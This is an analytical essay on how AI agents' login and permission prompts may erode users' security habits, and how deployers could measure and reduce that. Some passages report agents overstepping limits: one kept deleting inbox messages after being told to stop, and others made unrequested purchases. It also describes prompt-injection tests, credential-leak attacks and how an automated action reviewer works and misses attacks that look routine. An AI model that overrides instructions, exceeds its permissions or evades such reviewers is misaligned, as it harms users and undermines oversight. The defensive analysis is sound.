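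A company can measure an agent's effect on users by randomizing the agent's behavior. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, which favored a randomly assigned option on questions of judgment. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. A similar trial could vary how often an agent asks for a login, or whether it explains why it needs one.

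These experiments can show that one design is worse than another, but not whether either is worse than having no agent. If prompts and automated review loosened people's habits equally, the deployer would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that neither did harm. The designs also have to differ a lot. The two banner frequencies in the cookie study by Farronato and colleagues may have been too similar to reveal an effect.

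To compare the agent with no agent, a deployer can randomly invite some non-users to try it, perhaps with a free subscription. Some will decline, and some people without an invitation will sign up anyway, so the analysis compares everyone invited with everyone not invited. Suppose 30% of the invited group use the agent and 25.4% fail a phishing test, compared with 10% and 25.0% of the uninvited group. The invitation raised use by 20 percentage points and the failure rate by 0.4 points, so using the agent raises the failure rate by an estimated 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 points.

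That estimate applies to people who use the agent because of the invitation, and enthusiasts who had already signed up might respond differently. The estimate assumes the invitation affects security only by getting people to use the agent. But an email offering a free subscription and asking the reader to sign in looks a lot like phishing, so the invitation itself could teach people a bad habit. Sending the other group an equally official-looking offer for something unrelated would mostly solve this problem.

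A staggered release is even cheaper. The company gives groups of customers a new feature on different dates, in random order, and compares those who have it with those who don't yet. The comparison ends when the last group gets the feature, so it can miss slow changes, including most changes in norms. Companies also tend to choose the order for business reasons rather than at random. Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026 but left it optional for large organizations, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Large organizations differ from individual and team customers in so many ways that comparing them would be a poor way to measure the effect of automated review.

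### Experiments that include non-users

All of these experiments assume that the agent doesn't affect people who don't use it. If norms spread, that assumption is wrong, and the experiments will underestimate the harm. Suppose the agent lowers users' security scores by 2 points and the scores of people around them by 0.5 points. Comparing the two groups would show an effect on users of 1.5 points instead of 2.

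A deployer can capture the effect on other people by assigning whole regions as well as individuals:

1. It randomly divides regions into two groups, one with many invitations and one with few.
2. Within each region, it chooses at random whom to invite, perhaps 40% of adults in the first group and 5% in the second.
3. An outside firm gives the same tests and surveys to invited and uninvited people everywhere.
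4. Researchers compare uninvited people in the two groups of regions. None of them got an invitation, so any difference should come from living among more users.
5. They compare invited and uninvited people within the same region to estimate the additional effect of an invitation.

Some uninvited people will start using the agent because their friends do. This is part of the agent's effect on others, but researchers should also report results for those who never used it. The trial could give the first real estimate of the social multiplier for sharing passwords.

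A trial that compares regions would miss some of the effect, because people have friends and colleagues in other regions, which makes the groups more alike. If a national advertising campaign made everyone more relaxed about giving agents their passwords, habits would change equally in all regions and the trial would not detect it. Households are easier to recruit. The deployer could invite one adult in each of a random set of homes and test the other adults, but this would not measure the influence of colleagues and friends.

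### How many people a trial needs

A common rule of thumb for comparing two equal groups is

n = 16p(1 − p) / δ²

where n is the number of people per group, p is the usual rate of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. It gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

If 25% of people normally fail a test request, detecting a rise to 27% takes 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.02² = 7,500 people per group. Fraud is much harder to measure because it is rare and the change would be small. If 1% of people lose money in a year, detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points takes 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001², or about 158,000 people per group. If Anthropic had split its 1,053 testers into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 6 percentage points or more in the share who refused the dangerous command.

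Assigning households or regions raises these numbers, because people in the same place tend to be alike and each additional person provides less new information. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of people tested in each household or region, and ρ runs from 0, if they are no more alike than strangers, to 1, if they are identical. With invented but plausible values of ρ, the number of people needed per group is:

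| Outcome | Individuals | Households of 2 (ρ = 0.2) | Regions of 1,000 (ρ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test request, 25% to 27% | 7,500 | 9,000 | 82,000 |
| Yearly fraud, change of 0.1 points | 158,000 | 190,000 | 1.74 million |

The household trial needs only slightly more people than a trial that tests individuals, while the regional trial needs about 11 times as many. With ρ at 0.01, the fraud trial would need at least 1,584 regions per group, however many people it covered in each. The total of nearly 3,200 regions is more than the number of counties in the United States, about 3,100. If ρ were 0.001, about 160 regions per group would be enough, with 100,000 people in each region. The deployer should therefore estimate ρ from existing bank records before promising a fraud trial.

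Invitations also increase the number of people a trial needs. In the example where they raised use by 20 points, a 2-point effect on users produced a difference of only 0.4 points between the groups. Detecting that takes 187,500 people per group, 25 times as many as detecting a 2-point difference. Effects on non-users may be even smaller. If their failure rate rose by 0.2 points, the trial would need 750,000 people per group before the correction for regions.

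A large deployer has enough users for the smaller trials and can afford the outside tests of 7,500 people per group. A convincing trial measuring fraud across whole regions would probably need several companies and banks to cooperate.

### Whether language models can replace participants

At these sample sizes, a company might be tempted to simulate participants with language models. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well this works, using the real answers of 1,000 people from five studies, one of them about permissions for AI agents. The study gave nine models information about each person, such as their experience with AI and their general views on privacy, and had them predict what that person had said about sharing data.

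The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so random guessing would score between 20% and 25%. But the same model scored 36.3% without any information about the person, so the personal information added only about 4 percentage points.

The models did worst with people who had the most experience of AI, the people a deployer most needs to simulate. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models associate experience with willingness to share data, when many experienced users are more restrictive than that. A simulation with this bias would suggest that using agents makes people careless, whether or not it does. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that simulations can't fully replace studies with people.

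A deployer mostly needs to predict averages, which should be easier than predicting individuals. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could reproduce the overall results of 15 earlier studies. The models averaged 50 to 64 out of 100, although some setups scored above 95 on particular tests of behavior.

Those high scores are of limited use to a deployer, who needs to know the size of an effect, because the paper's formula rewards simulations for getting the direction right and exaggerating the size. A simulation in which 70% of people disclose something on a casual-looking website and 50% do so on a formal one scores about 54, even if real people behaved in exactly that way. A simulation that finds no effect scores 50. A score above 95 requires the behavior to be more than 63 times as common in one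 condition as in the other, and few experiments on people find a difference nearly that large.

Li and colleagues also left out studies that required long-term records, and Flemings and Annavaram used only questionnaires, so neither benchmark can show whether a model simulating a person would stop reading prompts after three weeks. For now, simulated participants seem most useful for finding confusing questions before real people see them.

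### Consent, deception and privacy

A security test often works only if people don't know exactly when it is coming. For tests outside the product, people could agree in advance to receive simulated scams at unannounced times over the next six months. Expecting the scams will make them more careful, but it should do so in every group. Test prompts inside the product carry less risk, so a clear notice, an easy way to opt out and an immediate explanation may be enough. Non-users have never accepted the product's terms, so the deployer should test them only if they volunteer.

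Some deceptions would be wrong even with general consent. A test shouldn't tell people, for example, that a relative is in the hospital or that their savings are gone. An ethics board outside the company should approve the messages and be able to stop the trial if one group starts losing accounts.

Testing can also cause the problem it is meant to measure. Hydari and colleagues suggest that employees became bolder because clicking on a simulated phishing email led to a friendly lesson and no bad consequences. Employees who spent longer on the lesson were slightly more likely to click again than those who closed it quickly, though the two groups may differ in other ways. To check whether repeated testing makes people less careful, a deployer could test some randomly chosen people only once, at the end, and see whether they do better than people it has tested repeatedly.

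Researchers often need very little personal data. Sawaya and colleagues asked 228 people for three months of browsing history, but collected only site names and visit times, not full web addresses. Participants could delete anything they didn't want to share before uploading it. Only 24 did, and they removed about 9% of their entries on average. In a trial of agents, an independent organization could match the list of invited people with banks' fraud records and give researchers only the totals. The deployer would then never see anyone's bank records, and the banks would never learn who used an agent.

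### Why a company might not look

A deployer has good reasons not to run these trials. If it found that its agent made the public easier to defraud, it might lose customers, and the victims' lawyers could use the result against it. A deployer that never runs them can truthfully say that it has no evidence of harm. Companies can also publish only the results that suit them, and outsiders can't know how many unfavorable ones they have withheld.

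A company could publish the trial's design, main outcome measure and sample size before the trial starts, and commit to letting outside researchers publish the result whatever it is. Willison found Anthropic's case for automated review largely convincing but still wanted more independent confirmation of its security claims.

Outside access to company data has worked before. The security company Symantec gave researchers access to data from its home customers' computers, covering 2008 to 2014, through a system called WINE. Redmiles and colleagues used it to measure how far what people said about updating differed from what they did. To study agents, researchers would need not only logs but also a record of which users the company had assigned to which design, and ideally some say in the assignment.

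### Results that would count for and against harm

A deployer should decide in advance how large an effect would be worth acting on. Otherwise it will be easy to dismiss a small increase or celebrate a small decrease. The following results would support the claim that agents weaken public security:

- Users miss more test prompts when the test comes 50th than when it comes 5th.
- People randomly invited to use an agent fail more phishing tests outside it, while accepting genuine requests about as often as before.
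- Uninvited people in regions with many invitations think that sharing passwords with software is more common, and fail more tests themselves.
- Account takeovers and fraud losses rise in the same groups.

The first result alone would show only that people stop reading an agent's prompts. If the second appeared without the third, agents would be putting their own users at risk but probably not changing norms, at least locally. If people failed more tests but lost less money, the agent's protection might be outweighing the damage to their habits, which would be evidence against overall harm.

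Finding no difference is evidence against harm only if the trial was large enough. Suppose 25% of people fail a test in both groups. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.4 points better to 5.4 points worse, so agents could still be causing serious harm. With 7,500 in each, it runs from about 1.4 points better to 1.4 points worse, which would rule out the 2-point rise in the failure rate that the trial was designed to detect.

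## What a deployer can do to reduce the harm

A deployer decides what its agent asks for, how often it asks, and what the user has to do to approve. How the agent signs in mostly affects carry-over, because it determines which habits users practice. How it handles permission mostly affects habituation. Norms are harder for one company to influence, and some of the measures that help most with habituation could make norms worse.

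### Keeping the password away from the agent

The safest thing to do with a password is not to give it to the agent at all. Claude's link to the password manager 1Password works this way. According to 1Password and Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, a login goes as follows:

1. The user connects the Claude desktop app to 1Password once. 1Password checks the app's digital signature so that other software can't pose as Claude.
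2. When Claude reaches a login page, it names the site and can give a short reason. 1Password treats both as unproven claims and uses them only to find matching logins.
3. The 1Password desktop app shows the user which login it would release. The user approves it, picks another or refuses, and confirms with a fingerprint or similar check.
4. 1Password's browser extension makes sure that the page matches the website saved with the login. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in and submits the form.
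5. If the login fails, the extension clears the form before Claude looks again.
6. The extension forgets the login when the task ends, or after nine hours at most.

A model can't leak a password it never had. This protection addresses a known vulnerability, since researchers had recently tricked AI browsers, including Claude's own extension, into leaking credentials, according to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*. The site check in step 4 resembles the address check that reduced leaks in CredLeakBench, but ordinary software performs it, so a persuasive web page can't override it.

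But 1Password accepts the risk that a hijacked agent can still misuse the account once it is signed in.

The arrangement also reaches few people so far. It is in beta and requires a Mac, a paid Claude plan and a 1Password subscription, and only about a third of Americans use any password manager. For those who have it, it takes little effort to use. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) gives the example of someone whose audiobook credits are about to expire. The user asks Claude to pick a title from their wishlist and approves the login without typing anything.

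ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* says that Claude can use several sites in a task without a credential prompt at each step. This reduces interruptions, but one careless approval can give access to several accounts.

Nobody seems to have measured what people learn from logging in like this. They still get used to approving requests, but they stop typing a password whenever software asks for one. It probably also helps that the request appears in a separate app. Someone used to approving requests by fingerprint in a desktop app might find it odd when a web page asks for their master password, although password managers sometimes ask for it too.

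### Making the habit itself safe

People stop paying attention to anything they do often enough. A deployer can try to prevent this, or design the login so that people can safely do it without thinking. Karlof, Tygar and Wagner (2009) proposed the second approach in *Conditioned-safe ceremonies and a user study of an application to web authentication*. A "ceremony" is a security protocol that includes people's actions, and a conditioned-safe one takes advantage of their tendency to follow simple rules.

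*A User Study Design for Comparing the Security of Registration Protocols* gives the example of how banks recognized a customer's new computer. Many banks asked a personal question, such as the name of a favorite teacher. Karlof, Tygar and Wagner explain that a fake site can ask the same question, and the customer gives away the answer by doing what they normally do. The alternative was to email the customer a link that works once. Clicking the link sends it to the real bank, and after that it no longer works. To steal it, a thief would have to get the customer to do something unfamiliar, such as copying the link into a box on another page.

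A study of 200 people published in 2009 tested this by having participants believe the study was about predicting which movies would earn the most. They logged in from their own computers over seven days, could earn up to $41, and faced a simulated attack after their fifth prediction. The email link was significantly more secure than the questions.

But a routine that is safe against one attack can be practice for another. The email link gets people used to clicking on login links in emails, which is how a lot of phishing starts. For an agent, then, it makes sense to go through the attacks one by one and ask what happens if the user responds as usual:

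| What the user is used to doing | Result if an attacker sets it off |
|---|---|
| Typing a password or code into a form | The attacker gets it |
| Pressing "Allow" when an app asks for access | A malicious app gets a token |
| Approving a login that 1Password fills in | A fake site gets nothing, but a hijacked agent gets into the real account |
| Confirming a passkey | The same |
| Opening the agent's app to look for waiting requests | Nothing, because the attacker's request isn't there |

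Passkeys protect even careless users from fake sites. The user's device keeps a private key and gives the website a matching public key. At sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, the user confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. The site then checks the signature. The browser offers a passkey only on the site it belongs to, so a fake site gets nothing it can use.

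Agents don't yet work easily with passkeys. Anthropic describes its 1Password feature as covering passwords and one-time codes. A phone's passkey normally works on another computer only when the two are within Bluetooth range, and a cloud browser may be running in a data center a thousand miles away. Many websites offer a password as a fallback, so an agent could get people who had switched to passkeys back into the habit of typing passwords. A deployer can avoid this by letting the user sign in on their own device, or by using a token where the site offers one.

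The last row of the table suggests a simple measure for agents that send text messages. The agent could text only that it has a question, without including a link or asking for a sensitive reply, and the user would open the app to answer. Banks have long told customers to do much the same with suspicious messages. I expect this would reduce carry-over more than any change to the text's wording, but no experiment has tested it.

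### Limiting what a login opens

Scoped tokens help mostly after something has gone wrong, but the access they allow is often broad. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), someone who lets an agent read one public comment thread on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, may also give it access to all their projects there. A deployer can start with read-only access, ask for more only when a task needs it, and close connections that nobody has used for a while.

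It can also make access expire, but a short lifetime means more requests. Suppose an agent orders groceries once a week and takes less than an hour:

| Access expires after | Approvals per year | Time the account is open |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 52 | About 2 days |
| 30 days | About 10 | About 313 days |
| Never | 1 | All year |

The 30-day limit is a poor compromise in this case, since it leaves the account open for 86% of the year and still requires ten approvals. Whether 52 approvals are too many depends on what the user has to do. A one-hour lifetime takes little more than a few seconds of the user's time a week if each approval is a fingerprint that a fake site can't use. But if users have to type a password each time, the deployer is protecting their accounts by giving them weekly practice at entering a password when asked, which is the habit phishing relies on.

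### Asking about fewer and bigger things

The simplest way to ask less often is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, though not always for safety reasons. The agent can also write the plan before reading any web page or email that might contain an attacker's instructions, so anything it later tries that isn't in the plan is easier to spot.

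This only works if software enforces the plan, because a model can ignore an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* begins with a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

For the few requests that remain dangerous, such as paying someone new, the deployer can use a design that users see nowhere else. The experiments with changing warnings and Chrome's redesign both suggest that appearance matters a lot. The design has to stay rare, so the product team can't use it to announce a new feature. The deployer could also require a different action, such as typing the amount, so that someone who has learned to click the blue button can't approve the request by reflex. This adds a few seconds to perhaps one action in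 a hundred.

Anthropic's automated reviewer is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code outside. Users who want to do that have to switch to another mode or run the command themselves. A rule like this doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, but it will sometimes block something the user is entitled to do.

### Reusing an approval within limits

"Always allow" buttons usually apply to a whole tool. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that reuses approvals more narrowly. It describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does (reading or deleting, for example). An action runs without a prompt only if it is no riskier in any of these four respects than one the user has already approved.

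Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question. The agent tries to search for prices, and the user allows searches in the sales folder. ConLeash then permits further searches there without asking, but asks again if the agent tries to search the user's whole home folder. If the user has also written a rule against sending outside files to strangers, ConLeash blocks an email containing such a file, even if the agent compressed it first, because ConLeash tracks where the contents came from.

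On 984 mostly artificial task records, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless actions and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded what the user had approved. In a replay of 50 real work sessions from six developers, it caught 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a boundary. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and a standing "Always allow" caught none.

That comparison favors ConLeash because its creators defined what counts as crossing a boundary. They acknowledge that auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and many of the 285 it allowed may have been acceptable to the user. Catching 278 crossings also means interrupting the user between five and six times in a session of only about 29 actions. Someone who gets that many prompts every day may well stop reading them.

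In a study with 16 people, participants chose a limited "Always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the usual unlimited kind. Fifteen preferred ConLeash. The study is tiny, and choosing a limited grant isn't the same as refusing a bad request. Thirteen of the 16 said beforehand that they used "Always allow" to get rid of prompts, so some may have picked the limited version for the same reason, though it would still do less damage.

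Delay is another obstacle. ConLeash takes only 8.2 milliseconds to check an action against the user's approvals, but it first has a language model classify the action, which takes 4.69 seconds. That would add over two minutes to an average session unless the software did the work in advance.

### Predicting what the user would say

A deployer can also have the assistant learn from a person's past answers and stop asking for permission. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an imaginary assistant should share certain data in a given situation, such as a Social Security number with a tax service. A model then predicted each person's answers from their other answers and those of similar people.

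The model was right 85.1% of the time. Predicting "always share" every time would have been right 69% of the time. Without a record of a person's earlier decisions, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. The improvement therefore comes from data on the person's earlier decisions, so a new user would have to answer questions for a while before the predictions became accurate.

For an agent, the errors matter more than the average accuracy. The model would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person wanted it never shared. Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4% by acting only on confident predictions, but those covered 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to answer the rest. The test also excluded every case in which people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, and these are presumably harder to predict.

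Prediction works worst for requests for account credentials, which matter most here. Credentials were one of the two types of data in the study that people disagreed about most, with an almost even split between sharing and withholding, so other people's choices are nearly useless as a guide. The model would also learn people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A product trained on the answers of habituated users would automatically repeat their habits.

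### Rules that people write for themselves

Standing rules seem appealing because the user decides calmly in advance and the agent asks less often. Ting Yan tested such rules in August 2026 on people who don't work in software, the group that matters most for consumer products. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

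One group approved every action. A second saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review plus prompts | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
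| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), which postponed most decisions, and they then approved 67% of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of such requests. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action and nothing the task needed, but only ten of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known that in advance, and outside the study a rule rarely separates harmful actions from necessary ones so cleanly.

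Some of these actions are debatable examples of overreaching. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and I might have too. But leaving that action out barely changes the gap. People with rules approved 61% of the remaining actions, while people asked to approve each action approved 32%.

Better reasons for caution are that the groups were small and nobody had real money or messages at stake. To even out the numbers, Yan also put all the late recruits in the group with rules, so 19 of its 35 members weren't randomly assigned, though the result was similar without the late recruits. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the group with rules still differed significantly from the group that approved every action, but not from the group with automated review.

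It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. They may have felt they had already dealt with safety, much as some employees took a phishing lesson as a sign that the company was protecting them. All three groups felt about equally in control, so asking users how safe they feel wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Before people choose an "ask" rule, a deployer could show them which actions would need their approval. It could also suggest narrow rules based on what they keep approving, such as allowing messages to one particular person. For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This seems promising because users usually wouldn't have to do anything, but the study didn't test it.

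### Letting a model do the reviewing

Auto mode is Anthropic's version of automated review. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, it has two parts. One scans what Claude reads, such as web pages, and warns Claude about text that looks like an attempt to hijack it. The other judges what Claude is about to do:

1. Actions that can't change anything, and edits to files in the current project, go ahead without review.
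2. For everything else, a quick filter answers yes or no. It errs toward blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. A slower check reconsiders whatever the filter stopped, this time reasoning step by step. That brings false alarms down to 0.4%.
4. If the check still objects, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations or the pages it has read. Claude therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving an action, and instructions that an attacker hides in a page don't reach the reviewer. Auto mode also ignores very broad permissions that users granted when they were tired of prompts, such as permission to run any Python program.

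In that first evaluation, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually recognized that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Someone who says "Clean up my branches" may not want Claude to delete colleagues' work from a shared server, and a consumer who says "Sort out my subscriptions" may not want any of them canceled.

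Later results were more favorable, including those from the experiment with paid testers and the comparison of flagged sessions. Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond Apollo's examples.

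Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, a similar feature.

| | No review of actions | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
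| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Comparing the results within each row of the table leads to a different conclusion from Anthropic's headline. Claude resisted nearly all of these attacks without a reviewer, so the test can't show much about what auto mode adds. OpenAI's reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison between companies is also shaky, because a competitor paid for it and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the result. With only 72 distinct scenarios, a few percent of attacks in new scenarios could still succeed even after a perfect score.

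OpenAI has at times been more hesitant. It kept its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of automatic approval at one point as a precaution, according to Hall, a writer at 9to5Mac. Codex also runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the damage if the reviewer approves a harmful one.

Willison objects to auto mode because a reviewer can judge only what it can see. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a helper program that steals the user's data. The command looks like any other installation step to a reviewer. Consumers face the same difficulty when an agent pays a fake shop, since the payment looks like one to a real shop. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. I think he's right that this should come first, but a consumer agent that can't reach email or money isn't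 much use for the tasks people want it to do.

### What happens when the prompts disappear

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It was already the default in Claude Code. The published results all come from Claude Code, so conclusions about ordinary consumers are mostly extrapolated from programmers.

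This probably reduces habituation, because users see fewer prompts and the ones that remain are more likely to matter. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer performs as it did in March. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. If it showed the blocked actions to the user, one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 when the agent asks about every action.

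Better-chosen prompts don't guarantee better answers, however. In Yan's study, the model flagged ten actions, seven of which were overreaching. People still approved those seven 46% of the time. The prompts didn't mention that a safety check had flagged the action, and saying so might have helped. But a safety check loses much of its advantage when it leaves the decision to the user, so it should probably block the worst actions outright.

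Turning permission prompts off by default could, however, weaken security norms. A prompt reminds people, if only weakly, that letting software into their email is a decision. When a well-known company turns the prompts off, its customers may conclude that unsupervised access needs no thought and tell their friends that the agent "just does it". Anthropic warns in its browser guide that no mode replaces the user's judgment, but a default setting reaches many more people than a help page.

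I don't think routine prompts are worth keeping just as reminders. Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands that the prompts mostly gave them practice at saying yes. There is a stronger case for keeping prompts for a few decisions, such as connecting a new account or paying someone new, and replacing the rest with a short record of what the agent did ("signed in to your bank, read two statements"). The record would still remind users what the agent is doing, without asking for a click. Users may not read it, but the deployer could check by occasionally including something they didn't ask for.

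A company that profits from smoother agents isn't well placed to judge whether auto mode improves safety. Anthropic says that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes, which would be a good reason to adopt it even if it did nothing for safety.

### Why one company acting alone may gain little

A deployer can protect its users' accounts on its own, but it needs others' help to protect public security norms, because people learn what is normal from every request they get, whoever sends it.

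Suppose the public gets 25 fraudulent requests for a password for every 100 honest ones, and the honest ones come in equal numbers from four companies' agents. Then 20% of the requests are fraudulent. If one company stops asking, the share rises only to 25%. If three stop, it reaches 50%, and if all four do, every such request is fraudulent and people can safely refuse them all. Most of the benefit comes only when the last company stops, but the first to stop has a clumsier login while its competitors carry on as before.

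Deployers can also make public promises, such as "Our agent will never ask for your password by text." Even people without an agent can learn this rule and pass it on. It's much more useful if it's true of all agents, because few people will remember which company promised what.

Existing standards leave most of this to each company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. As Li and colleagues explain, its specification requires apps to get the user's explicit consent before using a tool, but also states that the protocol can't enforce this. The protocol also provides no way to limit consent to particular files or recipients, or to withdraw it. An app can follow the standard whether it asks for consent every time or only once.

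Other efforts address related problems. Visa published a protocol in October 2025 that lets online shops distinguish recognized agents from malicious bots. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on applying existing identity standards, including OAuth, to AI agents, mainly those working inside organizations. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk and warns that people tend to rely on them too much, but agents that shop or sort email generally aren't in that class. None of these appears to cover how a consumer agent should ask its user for a login.

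A useful standard could have just three rules. Agents would never ask for a password or code in a conversation, text or phone call. Websites would give agents separate, limited access that expires, so that users didn't have to share their logins. Approval screens would always show, in the same place, who is asking for access, to what and for how long. The second rule is the hardest because it depends on banks, airlines and shops, some of which don't want agents on their sites. These sites would probably also have to stop agents from logging in with passwords, as Twitter and Google eventually did with outside apps.

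### How the measures compare

| Measure | Link it acts on | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password manager fills in the login | Carry-over, stolen credentials | 1Password's description of the design, no study of users | A hijacked agent can act once signed in |
| Passkeys | Carry-over, phishing losses | Fake sites can't use them, but no results with agents | Passwords as a fallback, sessions left open |
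| Login routines that are safe by habit | Carry-over | One study of 200 people by Karlof and colleagues, on an older kind of login | A habit that is safe against one attack may help another |
| Narrow, expiring tokens | Losses after a mistake | Follows from the design | Malicious apps, more requests to approve |
| Approval of whole plans | Habituation | Users reject plans more often, for unknown reasons | The agent departs from the plan |
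| Distinct design for rare, dangerous requests | Habituation, carry-over | Experiments with older warnings | Overuse, imitation by attackers |
| Reuse of approvals within limits | Habituation | Benchmark and 16 users, from Li and colleagues | Frequent prompts, slow checks |
| Prediction of the user's choices | Habituation | 85.1% accuracy on imaginary cases, from Wu and colleagues | Shares data that people want withheld, copies their mistakes |
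| Rules written by the user | Habituation | Weakest protection of three designs in Yan's study | Most rules say "ask", and people then say yes |
| Automated review | Habituation, hijacked agents | Several tests on coding, published by Anthropic | Attacks that look routine, unsupervised access becoming normal |
| Shared rules for all agents | Norms, carry-over | Reasoning and the history of password sharing | Companies and websites that don't take part |
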